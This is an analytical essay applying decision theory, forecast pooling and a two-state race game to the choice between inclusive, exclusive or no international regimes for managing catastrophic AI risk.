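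Weather forecasters have long used a simpler version of this rule. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, apply it to a system that must decide whether to send an AI's answer to a human reviewer. If the burden of a review is 20% of the damage a faulty answer would do, the system should ask for one when the chance of a fault exceeds 20%. A 30% chance would therefore justify a review, but not if the burden were 40% of the damage. The review in their example removes the whole danger, but an AI regime removes only part of it, so the formula above also divides by the share removed.

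### Published forecasts on the scale

The table applies the three formulas to some of the best-known forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100, treating each as if it were p.

| Forecast | No agreement | Inclusive regime | Exclusive regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 1.2 | 5.8 | 20.5 |
| 2% | 20 | 19 | 28 |
| 10% | 100 | 75 | 60 |
| 12% | 120 | 89 | 68 |
| 20% | 200 | 145 | 100 |

The 2% and 10% are the median expert's forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, and the 12% is the median expert's forecast in its 2022 tournament. The other two come from the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, where the median skeptic ended at 0.12% and the median worried participant at 20%. Each of the three verdicts has support from at least one of these forecasts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists a wider range of figures,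 from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, who both write about AI risk.

The 0.12% and 20% forecasts are for an existential catastrophe, but the others are for the death of a tenth of humanity, which the skeptics would surely have called more likely. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, and in the 2022 tournament the median superforecaster put the chance of such a death toll at 2.13%, which is high enough to change the verdict from no agreement to the inclusive regime.

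Another way to correct the mismatch is to keep the 0.12% risk and increase the loss assigned to the event. If an existential catastrophe counts as a loss of 10,000 units, the break-even risks fall to 0.17% and 0.5%, and a 0.12% risk still narrowly favors having no agreement.

None of the forecasts is conditional on there being no agreement either, so most of them probably understate p. In the extreme case, a forecaster is certain that there will be an agreement that removes 60% of the risk. If that forecaster reports 2%, they believe the risk without an agreement is 5%. The exclusive regime begins to win at 5%, although the reported figure supports the inclusive one. In this example the correction can multiply a forecast by 2.5 at most, which can change the verdict for someone who reports 2% or 3% but not for someone who reports 0.12% or 20%.

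The time horizon also matters, because the losses from a regime would keep adding up for as long as it lasted. The two groups' forecasts for a wider set of harms over a thousand years are 30% and 40%. Both are far above 5%, so both groups would prefer the exclusive regime if the losses stayed the same. If the losses were ten times as large, the break-even risks would rise to 16.7% and 50%, and both groups would prefer the inclusive regime. The figures are too loose to settle anything, since some of those harms are milder than a catastrophe worth 1,000 units, but they do show that a forecast needs the same end date as the losses it is compared with.

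### Combining two forecasts

A government that can't choose between the skeptics and the worried may try pooling, which means combining several people's probabilities into one by a mathematical rule. There are several such rules, and for 0.12% and 20% the rule decides the verdict:

| Rule | Pooled risk | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.06% | Exclusive regime |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.70% | Inclusive regime, barely |
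| Geometric mean of probabilities | 1.55% | No agreement |

The arithmetic mean is half the sum of the two probabilities. The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability to odds by dividing it by the chance that the event does not happen, so 20% becomes 0.25 and 0.12% becomes about 0.0012. The square root of the product of these odds is 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.70%. The geometric mean of probabilities is the square root of the product of the probabilities themselves, 0.0012 × 0.20.

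If the decision depended on whether a catastrophe was more likely than not, the choice between the first two rules would make no difference, because Tammet and colleagues prove that the arithmetic mean of two forecasts and the geometric mean of their odds always fall on the same side of 50%. But the thresholds here are 1.67% and 5%, and the two rules can fall on opposite sides of those. Choosing 1.70% over 1.55% matters little, since the inclusive regime beats no agreement by only a tenth of a unit at 1.70%. The important choice is between either of those figures and 10.06%.

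The best argument for the arithmetic mean is that it is correct when one of the forecasts is right and nobody knows which. Tammet and colleagues give the example of a question about "Cambridge" that could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of a yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and each reading is equally likely, the overall probability is 55%. The dispute over AI looks fairly similar, since AI can hardly be both the tool that one of Field's camps expects and the agent that the other fears.

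*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on an online forum, adds that probabilities are the right scale for decisions because expected losses are proportional to them. In the example, the exclusive regime loses 20.5 units if the skeptics are right and 100 if the worried are right. The average is 60.2, which is also the regime's loss at a pooled risk of 10.06%. The same holds for the other two options, so 10.06% is the only pooled number that gives the expected losses of somebody who thinks each group equally likely to be right.

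One objection to the arithmetic mean is that it almost ignores low forecasts. If the skeptics had said one in a billion instead of 0.12%, the mean would have fallen only from 10.06% to 10.00%. A commenter under the essay imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers. Nine say one in a hundred million and the tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in a hundred, which would make the ticket a bargain. Another commenter replies with a case in which the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine calculate a tiny number from the length of the sequence, but the tenth has looked it up and knows that every variant of the virus behind COVID-19 contains it. The forecasts look the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the forecasts can't distinguish a badly mistaken forecaster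 from an informed one.

In this example, the verdict depends heavily on how the two views are weighted, and an equal split is only one option. Let w be the probability that the worried view is right, so that the pooled risk is 0.12% + 19.88% × w. Then no agreement is best if w is below about 8%, the inclusive regime is best if w is between 8% and 25%, and the exclusive regime is best if w is above 25%. A Kenyan minister who finds the worried view implausible, but gives it a 10% chance of being right, has a reason to want some agreement.

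The case for the geometric mean of odds starts from the same weakness. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), this rule takes low probabilities from experts seriously. If one expert has good reason to say 0.001%, a pooled figure of 10% ignores that reason. The rule also handles new evidence better. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew 2017) lists, among the objections to arithmetic averaging, that the result depends on whether one pools before or after learning something. Suppose a safety test gives a result that both groups agree is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The arithmetic mean rises from 10.06% to 30.9% if the groups pool before updating, but to 25.2% if they update first. The geometric mean of odds is 6.5% in either order.

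The gap between 30.9% and 25.2% arises because the panel goes back to equal weights after every piece of news. The test result was less surprising to the worried group than to the skeptics, so it should have raised the weight of the worried view. The gap disappears if the panel updates the weights too, which makes it a weaker objection to averaging than it looks.

Some practical evidence favors the geometric mean of odds. Commenters under *Average probabilities, not log odds* report that it consistently beats the arithmetic mean on single yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. One of them also simulated experts who check the same stream of news at different times. Those who checked last tended to hold more extreme views, and a rule that gives extreme views more weight did better. But Metaculus questions usually resolve within months or a few years, when the person with the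 latest news often does know more. For questions about 2100, no forecaster has that advantage. Some common scores would also be a poor guide here. Tammet and colleagues note that the Brier score gives equal weight to every decision threshold between 0 and 100%, so a rule could score well while leading to poor decisions at thresholds as low as 2% and 5%.

The strongest point against the geometric mean of odds is that its answer depends on how people divide up the question. *Average probabilities, not log odds* has three experts assess three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The rule gives each event 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. Pettigrew counts in favor of geometric pooling that it always returns a consistent set of probabilities, but that holds when it covers all the outcomes together and rescales them to 100%. The probability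 of the first event then depends on whether anybody asked about the others, as the essay notes in its comments.

For AI, splitting the risk into parts before pooling the estimates could change the verdict. Suppose the worried group's 20% consists of 19% for an AI takeover and 1% for human misuse, while the skeptics' 0.12% consists of 0.02% and 0.10%. The geometric mean of odds is then 0.68% for takeover and 0.32% for misuse, or 1.0% in total, compared with 1.70% when the risk isn't split. The best option changes from the inclusive regime to no agreement, although nobody has changed their mind. The arithmetic mean is 10.06% either way. The geometric mean of odds also becomes zero if anyone says exactly 0%, as LeCun does in *The Economics of p(doom)*, whatever everybody else says.

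Tammet and colleagues work out when this rule is exactly right. It is right for two experts with the same evidence, but if they interpret it the same way, they would report the same number, leaving nothing to pool. It is also right for two experts who start from an even chance, have separate evidence and each overstate its strength by a factor of two on a logarithmic scale. In that case, the skeptics' justified forecast would be 3.4% and the worried group's 33%. It is hard to see why either group should have started from an even chance of catastrophe.

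If the two groups had gathered separate evidence and reported it accurately, the right method would be to multiply their odds and correct for the risk they both started from. A shared starting point of 1% would give a pooled risk of 2.9%. A starting point of 0.5% would give 5.6%, because the worried group must then have found stronger evidence to reach 20%. But the groups had read the same material and each other's arguments. Tammet and colleagues also simulated experts with some shared and some private evidence. No fixed adjustment to the odds recovered the right answer, because the adjustment needed varied from case to case.

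The geometric mean of probabilities is a poor way to combine these forecasts, though it tends to give low estimates, which would help if forecasters exaggerate rare dangers. *Aggregating forecasts* explains that it treats probabilities near 0 differently from probabilities near 1. If the same two groups are asked for the chance of no catastrophe, they say 99.88% and 80%, and the geometric mean is 89.4%. That implies a 10.6% chance of catastrophe, while the direct question gave 1.55%. The rule is unsuitable here because it can support either an exclusive regime or no agreement, depending on how an official words the question.

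The arithmetic mean therefore has the better case for choosing between regimes, provided that whoever uses it states the weights. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, which are also a pooling rule, but one whose weights are set implicitly by the choice of panel. If a panel has eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts, the median lies somewhere between the two groups' forecasts. If one more skeptic joins, the median becomes the forecast of the most worried skeptic.

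### A game between two states

Governments try to estimate p, but p also affects what they do, and therefore which agreements they would join and keep. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between two states that are trying to build superintelligence. Critics of a moratorium usually say that each state gains by racing whatever the other does, and the paper uses the game to work out when that is true.

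Each state either races or pauses. It may then win safely, which is worth 1, or lose safely, which is worth 1 − W. W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes all). The third possible outcome is that control of the technology fails and both states get −C, where C is the harm from uncontrolled AI. C can be greater than 1, because extinction may be far worse than winning is good.

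Two more variables determine who wins. The capability gap, Δ, is the lead of the stronger state (the Frontrunner) over the weaker one (the Laggard). Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how much luck affects the outcome. If both states make the same choice, the Frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% when they are level and rises toward 100% as the lead grows.

A state that pauses takes no risk, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that control fails. Racing gives a speed advantage over a rival that pauses, which Roussel and colleagues set at B = r/σ, where r is the 15% risk. A state that pauses may still win, but more slowly.

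Comparing the expected payoffs gives each state two thresholds for C. With q as the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, a state does best to pause

- if its rival also pauses, when C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e^(−B))q − 1;
- even if its rival races, when C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r)(e^B − 1)q − 1.

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, each of two evenly matched states will join a pause once C exceeds 1.6, meaning that losing control is more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Each will pause alone only once C exceeds 8.9. These thresholds separate three of the model's four "strategic worlds". Below 1.6 both states race (Preemption), and above 8.9 both pause without needing any assurance (Safe Harmony). In between (Trust), each would pause if it were sure that the other would, and would race otherwise. An agreement with inspections would do the most good in Trust, because the states lack only that assurance.

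The fourth world, Subversion, occurs only when there is a gap between the states. With Δ = 0.2, the Frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning, and once C exceeds 1.35 it pauses whatever the Laggard does. The Laggard has much less to lose by racing and joins the pause only when C exceeds 3.6. Between those values, the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard tries to overtake it. The range of C that each of the four worlds covers depends on the other variables. A smaller advantage for the winner or more uncertainty about the technology makes a pause easier to sustain.

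Roussel and colleagues defend the 15% in a footnote. They write that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%, but that the chance of a broader catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of control, is much higher. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51.4% gave such disasters at least a 10% chance, and in an earlier survey the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. Roussel and colleagues call 15% an evidence-based estimate and acknowledge the uncertainty of the studies behind it.

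The evidence is about as compatible with 5% or 25% as it is with 15%. If fewer than half of the researchers put the risk at 10% or more, the median is below 10%. The surveys also covered the risk from AI in general, whereas the model's input is the risk when a state that cut corners builds superintelligence first.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas allow other risk values, but they report results only for 15%. The next table gives the thresholds for two level states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before. In the first pair of columns, the speed gained by racing rises with the risk, as in the model. In the second pair, it stays at the model's value for a 15% risk.

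| Risk if a racing state wins | Join a pause (speed rises with risk) | Pause alone (speed rises with risk) | Join a pause (speed fixed) | Pause alone (speed fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | C ≥ 3.8 | C ≥ 4.2 | C ≥ 38 | C ≥ 171 |
| 5% | C ≥ 2.9 | C ≥ 5.2 | C ≥ 6.8 | C ≥ 32 |
| 15% | C ≥ 1.6 | C ≥ 8.9 | C ≥ 1.6 | C ≥ 8.9 |
| 30% | C ≥ 0.6 | C ≥ 21 | C ≥ 0.3 | C ≥ 3.1 |

In the model as published, a higher risk makes a joint pause easier and a lone pause harder. A lone pause gets harder because a riskier race is also a faster one, so a state that pauses alone falls further behind. This makes sense if r stands for how many corners a racer cuts. But the skeptics and the worried disagree about how dangerous a given amount of corner-cutting would be. To model their dispute, the speed should stay fixed. A higher risk then makes both kinds of pause easier, and the choice of 15% matters far more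 than in the published model. At 1%, a state would join a pause only if losing control were 38 times as bad as winning is good.

Two governments that disagree about the risk may therefore be unable to pause together. Suppose one believes the risk is 15%, the other believes it is 1%, and both put C at 5. The first would join a pause, but the second would race even if the first stopped. The first would then race too, because 5 is below the 8.9 at which it would pause alone. Roussel and colleagues assume a single C that both states know, and leave differing beliefs to future work. They argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing the 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and the declaration that 28 countries signed at that year's Bletchley Park summit. However, a trend in public concern is weak evidence of what two particular governments believe.

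The assumption that pausing is perfectly safe also favors a moratorium. If a pause cut the risk by 60%, from 15% to 6%, and racing gained speed in proportion to the extra risk, the threshold for joining would rise from 1.6 to about 2.1. The game also has only two states. Roussel and colleagues justify this by the concentration of computing power and talent in a few places, and expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain. Because the model leaves out states like Kenya, it can't show whether a pact between the two leaders should also bind everyone else. It does bear on whether an inclusive regime is feasible, because that depends on the leading states accepting limits on themselves, which they are more likely to do if they believe the risk is high. So someone who defends an exclusive regime by putting the risk at 20% also gives the leaders a reason to join an inclusive one.

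### If the risk exceeds X

The size of a regime's benefit depends on the risk, p, and so does Buchanan and Keohane's "sufficiently grim" excuse for its faults. At a risk of 20%, the exclusive regime in the example saves 100 units compared with no agreement, and its defenders can also excuse its faults by arguing that the alternative was terrible. At 2%, it loses 8 units and its defenders no longer have that excuse. An unqualified verdict that the regime is legitimate or illegitimate therefore mostly reflects an estimate of p.

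It is better to state the verdict conditionally, with one risk threshold for comparative benefit and another for the excuse. The threshold for comparative benefit can be lower than the 5% at which the exclusive regime becomes the best option, because an alternative undermines an institution's legitimacy only if it is *significantly* better. Suppose the parties agree that a difference of 3 units or less is not significant. If p is the risk without an agreement, the inclusive regime is better by 15 − 300p units, which is more than 3 only when p is below 4%. The parties could then say that the exclusive regime meets the condition if p exceeds 4% and the regimes' costs and effects on the risk are as supposed. Between 4% and 5%, it would be legitimate on this count without being the best option.

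Excusing a fault, such as members exempting themselves from inspection, should require a higher risk estimate than finding the regime beneficial. The parties might set that threshold at 10%, and Buchanan and Keohane's other conditions for an exception would still apply. A forecaster who puts the risk at 7% would then find the regime beneficial but its exemptions inexcusable. With a single threshold, an argument that the ban does some good could also be used to excuse its members from inspection.

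Skeptics and worried people can both accept statements of this form without giving up their estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly works through scenarios instead of making a prediction, because forecasts range from 0% to almost 100%. A conditional verdict does not settle whether the Kenyan minister should comply, but it makes clear what each side has to defend. If Kenya rejects the regime for lack of benefit, it has to argue that the risk is below 4%, or dispute the costs or the cut in risk. The members have to argue that the risk is above 4%, and explain how they weighted the forecasts to reach that estimate.

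The verdict can also change while the regime stays the same. At an estimated risk of 2%, the exclusive regime fails. One test result of the kind described earlier, four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not, would raise the estimate to about 7.5%, and the regime would pass. If later evidence lowered the estimate below 4%, the members would have to lift the ban or find another justification for it.

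## Decision rules for when no probability is agreed

The Kenyan minister may have to accept or refuse the ban before anyone settles whether the risk is above 4%. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing in that position. Most of them need only a range of probabilities, and the example has an obvious one, from the median skeptic's 0.12% to the median worried participant's 20%. These are the expected losses at the two ends, with a catastrophe again costing 1,000 units:

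| Option | Loss if p is 0.12% | Loss if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1.2 | 200 |
| Inclusive regime | 5.84 | 145 |
| Exclusive regime | 20.48 | 100 |

Almost everyone accepts the first step, which is to drop any dominated option. An option is dominated if another is at least as good whatever the truth turns out to be, and better in at least one case. Here this step removes nothing, because each option is best somewhere in the range. If everyone agreed that the risk was at least 6%, the exclusive regime would dominate the other two and nobody would need a further rule. Dominitz and Manski (2025) hold in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that there is no single best way to choose among the remaining options, only reasonable ways.

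### Looking at the worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. In its simplest form, it compares outcomes without considering how likely they are. A catastrophe could happen with no agreement, under the inclusive regime or under the exclusive one, so the three options tie if the costs of the regimes are left out. If those costs are counted, the worst outcomes are losses of 1,000 with no agreement, 1,005 under the inclusive regime and 1,020 under the exclusive one. Maximin then favors no agreement, because that option saves the cost of inspections if a catastrophe happens anyway. People who defend a ban by pointing to the worst case usually mean that the ban makes it less likely, which this version of maximin doesn't take into account.

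*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all either red or black. Urn A has 50 of each, and nobody knows the mix in urn B. A correct bet on the color of a ball drawn from either urn wins $100. People typically don't mind which color they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability for urn B can explain this, because red and black would each need a chance below 50%.

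Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people who know too little to settle on one probability consider a whole set of them, and value each bet by its lowest expected payoff across the set. If urn B could hold anything from 40 to 60 black balls, a bet on either color has a lowest expected payoff of $40, compared with $50 for urn A. They prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions chooses as if by this rule. The most distinctive condition, uncertainty aversion, requires that a mixture of two equally good bets be at least as good as either, because mixing is a form of hedging.

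In the AI example, the set contains every value of p from 0.12% to 20%. All three expected losses rise with p, so each is highest at 20%. The losses at that value are 200 with no agreement, 145 under the inclusive regime and 100 under the exclusive regime, so maxmin expected utility favors the exclusive regime. There is no tie, because the rule takes into account how likely a catastrophe is under each option, not just whether one is possible.

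The rule gives the same result as the worried group's own estimate. A skeptic who accepts the rule has conceded the argument, since the verdict would be the same whether the bottom of the range were 0.12% or 4%. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) make a more general form of this objection. They compare the set of probabilities to a committee and argue that the rule gives its most extreme members too much power. If 99 experts put the risk at 1%, where having no agreement is best, and one puts it at 20%, the rule still favors the exclusive regime.

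### Looking at regret

Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. The shortfall is the regret. If the risk is 20%, the exclusive regime is best with a loss of 100, so a government that chose the inclusive regime has a regret of 45. In the example the largest regret always occurs at one end of the range:

| Option | Regret if p is 0.12% | Regret if p is 20% |
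|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 100 |
| Inclusive regime | 4.64 | 45 |
| Exclusive regime | 19.28 | 0 |

The exclusive regime comes out best again, with a largest regret of 19.28. But whether the two rules agree depends on the numbers. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases. If the exclusive regime costs 50 units instead of 20, its loss is 50.48 at the bottom of the range and 130 at the top. Maxmin expected utility still favors it, because 130 is less than the inclusive regime's 145. But its largest regret is now 49.28, while the inclusive regime's is only 15, so minimax regret favors the inclusive regime. The rules disagree whenever the exclusive regime costs between about 33 and 65 units. Excluded states therefore have a reason to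 prefer minimax regret, which rejects the exclusive regime at a much lower cost.

Evidence that has no effect under maximin can also change the choice under minimax regret. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) describes a planner who knows how well off people are under the current policy but knows only how many of them would prefer a new one. Under maximin, the planner keeps the current policy however many people prefer the new one, because the new one might turn out worse. Under minimax regret, the planner switches once enough people prefer the new policy. If average welfare under the current policy is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the planner switches when more than 60% prefer the new one.

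Climate economists have used both rules. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of models that combine the climate with the economy, describes maximin as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so. Minimax regret can still lead to strict policies. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) calculates how far each policy falls short of the best one for each of many versions of such a model. The policy with the smallest maximum regret cuts emissions faster than one based on averaging the models.

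Unlike maximin, minimax regret can also distinguish between the regimes when it compares outcomes directly. If the exclusive regime would prevent every catastrophe that the inclusive one would, and some others, its largest regret is its cost of 20 units. The inclusive regime's largest regret is 985, which occurs if there is a catastrophe that the exclusive regime would have prevented. But the inclusive regime might also prevent a catastrophe that the exclusive one would not, perhaps because an excluded state built a dangerous system in secret. If we include that possibility, the exclusive regime's largest regret rises to 1,015 and the inclusive regime becomes the better choice. This holds however unlikely the added possibility is, as long as it could happen.

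Under minimax regret, the ranking of two options can depend on a third that nobody chooses. If the exclusive regime costs 34 units, its largest regret is 33.28 and the inclusive regime's is 31, so the inclusive regime ranks higher. Suppose the parties then agree that they will sign something, which removes "no agreement" from the list of options. At the bottom of the range, the best remaining choice is the inclusive regime, with a loss of 5.84, compared with 1.2 for no agreement. The exclusive regime's largest regret therefore falls to 28.64, and it now ranks above the inclusive regime. A chairperson could reverse the ranking this way by declaring that going home without a treaty was "not an option", even though no party had wanted to go home. Maxmin expected utility doesn't have this problem, because it scores each option separately.

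### Weighing the best case against the worst

Hurwicz's rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, uses both ends of the range. The decision maker picks a weight α between 0 and 1 for the worst case and gives the rest of the weight to the best case:

score = α × (largest expected loss) + (1 − α) × (smallest expected loss)

The option with the lowest score is best. The scores are 1.2 + 198.8α for no agreement, 5.84 + 139.16α for the inclusive regime and 20.48 + 79.52α for the exclusive regime. No agreement is best if α is below about 0.08, the inclusive regime is best from there up to about 0.25, and the exclusive regime is best above that. Setting α to 1 gives maxmin expected utility. If the rule were applied to outcomes, it would favor no agreement at every α, because the best and worst outcomes of no agreement are both slightly less bad than those of the regimes.

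These cut-offs match the weights on the worried group's forecast at which the verdict changed under averaging, because each loss is linear in p. In this example, a government that uses Hurwicz's rule acts as if it believed in a single probability. But α expresses how cautious the government wants to be rather than a belief about probability, so a parliament could set it without asking any forecaster.

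That feature appeals to Farber (2022), whose article for the Institute for Law and AI, *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, recommends changes to the way American agencies analyze new regulations. When Farber wrote, agencies compared costs and benefits under 2003 guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Where scientists could not estimate likelihoods, the guidance suggested that agencies present several plausible scenarios and consider doing more research. Farber objects that the guidance didn't explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with the results, and fears that agencies will leave catastrophes at the margins of an analysis because they can't quantify them.

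Farber wants agencies to have a set of tools and to explain which ones they chose. These include better scenarios, preferably shared between agencies, and computer methods that test a policy in many simulated futures. Farber also sees several advantages in α-maxmin, Hurwicz's rule applied to a set of probability distributions. It needs only simple arithmetic and three decisions from an official: the best case plausible enough to consider, the worst case worth considering, and how optimistic or pessimistic to be between them. For instance, if the expected harm is $1 billion under one model and $10 billion under another, an official who gives the worse model a weight of 0.3 would treat the harm as $3.7 billion, before any adjustment for risk aversion. Elected officials, journalists and outside experts can follow and criticize a choice like that. To organize the discussion, Farber proposes adapting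 the wording that agencies already use for uncertainty in environmental impact statements, because courts have interpreted it.

Farber doesn't expect any one method to prove best in all situations, and calls the choice an "embarrassment of riches". Farber writes that the α rule can be understood as minimizing regret over both disasters and missed opportunities, but that reading is doubtful because the rule can conflict with minimax regret. If the exclusive regime costs 50 units, a government with an α of 0.8 prefers it, while minimax regret favors the inclusive regime. A larger difficulty is that the proposal assumes the official choosing α answers to everyone affected. The US government can set α for a rule that binds American companies, but if it set α for an exclusive regime, Kenyans would bear much of the cost of its caution and could not vote it out.

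Mogensen and Thorstad also object to Hurwicz's rule, because it ignores everything between the two extremes. If two drafts of a treaty do equally well at a risk of 0.12% and at 20%, but one does far better at 5%, the rule ranks them as equal. It would favor the draft that does worse at 5% if that draft were even slightly better at one of the extremes.

### Good enough over the widest range

Robust satisficing is the rule of choosing the option that stays acceptable over the widest range of assumptions. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, recommend it for long-term policy as part of a method called Robust Decision Making. Instead of searching for the best option, a government decides how large a loss it can tolerate and checks how high the risk could be before each option exceeds it:

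| Option | Acceptable up to, if the tolerable loss is 30 | Acceptable up to, if the tolerable loss is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | p = 3% | p = 5% |
| Inclusive regime | p = 3.6% | p = 6.4% |
| Exclusive regime | p = 2.5% | p = 7.5% |

With a tolerable loss of 30 units, the inclusive regime is acceptable over the widest range, while with 50 units, the exclusive regime is. The result changes at 40 units, which is the loss under either regime at their break-even risk of 5%.

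Engineers often begin with a requirement. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson 2018) describes a simplified study of Boston's water supply that began by requiring the reservoirs to have a 95% chance of meeting demand in any year. The researchers then worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing system fail. Climate scientists only had to judge whether the future climate would fall within that range, which is much easier than forecasting it in detail. For an AI regime, forecasters would only have to say whether the risk was above a threshold such as 7.5%, although present estimates disagree even about that.

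Under this rule, it doesn't matter how far a loss exceeds the tolerable level. With a tolerable loss of 30 units, the rule favors the inclusive regime, even though at a 20% risk that regime loses 145 units and the exclusive regime loses 100. Both losses are unacceptable, but a government that thought 20% was a serious possibility would care about the difference.

### Two tests of robust satisficing

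Mogensen and Thorstad first ask whether robust satisficing depends on a hidden probability. Saying that one range is wider than another requires a way to measure ranges. The choice of measure doesn't matter in the table above, since every range starts at the bottom and the larger ones contain the smaller ones. It does matter if a government sets a limit on regret, as users of Lempert's method usually do. With a limit of 10 units, the inclusive regime is acceptable from 0.12% to 8.3% and the exclusive regime from 1.7% to 20%. The exclusive regime's range is wider in percentage points, at 18.3 against 8.2. But experts disagree about AI by factors of a hundred, so measuring in multiples is at least as natural. The inclusive regime's range is then wider, because its upper end is 69 times its lower end, compared with 12 times for the exclusive regime.

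Choosing between those scales is very close to choosing how likely each part of the range is. Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that evidence too poor to support one probability of catastrophe could support a probability for each possible probability. They also recall an argument by the statistician Leonard Savage that anyone with such second-order probabilities could average them into a single ordinary one, which would leave no deep uncertainty.

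Mogensen and Thorstad offer one possible reply. If the evidence is vague, the right response may be an equally vague belief, represented by the whole set of probabilities. No single probability in the set would then be the correct one, and a measure of the set's size would not be a probability of anything. They are unsure how convincing this is, partly because people who use these methods tend to say that the probabilities are unknown, which suggests that one of them is right. The reply seems weak for AI, because the skeptics' and the worried group's accounts of AI can't both be true.

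They also ask why a government should look for an option that is good enough over a wide range of probabilities instead of one that is best over a wide range, which is the domain criterion of the operations researcher Martin Starr. In the example, the exclusive regime is best from 5% to 20%, which is most of the range in percentage points. Measured in multiples, having no agreement is best over the widest range, from 0.12% to 1.67%, a factor of about 14.

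Mogensen and Thorstad treat each probability in the set as a voter. Under Starr's criterion, each voter names its favorite option, as in an ordinary election. Under robust satisficing, each voter approves every option it finds acceptable. An ordinary election can split the vote between similar options. In their example, 60% of voters prefer a combination of carbon taxes and subsidies to a tax alone. If two versions of the combination are on the ballot, each gets 30% and the tax wins with 40%. Approval voting avoids this, because most voters who accept one version would accept the other. Support for an inclusive regime could split in the same way, because states could draft it in a dozen slightly different versions.

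Robust satisficing protects against split votes only if acceptability means a fixed level of loss. A limit on regret depends on which options are available, so adding a new draft can make an acceptable option unacceptable. Lempert and colleagues prefer regret because officials want choices that will not look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad consider protection against split votes much more important, and they add that a catastrophe is bad in absolute terms. If the Earth were about to become uninhabitable and nothing could prevent it, there would be no regret in the technical sense, but it would still be a catastrophe. They don't claim to have vindicated robust satisficing. Other voting methods, with no threshold of acceptability, might be better still, and nobody can yet check robust satisficing's record on long-term policy because the long-term results aren't known.

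### Starting from a guess

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, is related to robust satisficing. The user starts with a best guess and a minimum standard, then works out how wrong the guess could be before each option fails the standard. The best option is the one that tolerates the largest error. With a guess of 2% and a tolerable loss of 50 units, having no agreement meets the standard for errors of up to 3 percentage points, the inclusive regime up to 4.4 and the exclusive regime up to 5.5. The exclusive regime is therefore best, as it was under robust satisficing.

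The guess makes more difference if the standard is a regret of at most 10 units. Someone who guesses 1% would reject the exclusive regime immediately, because its regret there is 14. The inclusive regime meets the standard up to 8.3% and comes out best. The exclusive regime meets it over 92% of the range in percentage points, but this doesn't count under the theory, because the test stops at the first failure. Someone who guesses 10% would reject the inclusive regime immediately and choose the exclusive one.

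The main criticism of info-gap theory is that it examines only possibilities near an initial guess. This is sensible if the guess is probably close, as it might be for the load on a bridge, but the theory's users recommend it for severe uncertainty, when the guess may be very far off. The critic who runs the website *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* sees "something suspect" in how both naive and more sophisticated users interpret the theory. The criticism is hard to answer for AI because reasonable guesses span the whole range, and the skeptics and the worried would each start from their own.

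### When it is reasonable to plan for the worst

The philosopher John Rawls, who relied on maximin in his theory of justice, considered it an unusual rule that suits special circumstances. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out the three conditions that Rawls gave:

- nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, or the probabilities are extremely uncertain;
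- the person choosing cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the rejected options have outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed the principle that governments should take precautions against the worst case when all three of these conditions hold. He asks the reader to choose between two options without knowing any probabilities. One leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. It seems foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50. Gardiner thought that climate change meets the conditions, since the world could afford to stabilize emissions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that any such principle captures people's intuitions about caution, and argues that a collection of practices from navigation captures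 them better.

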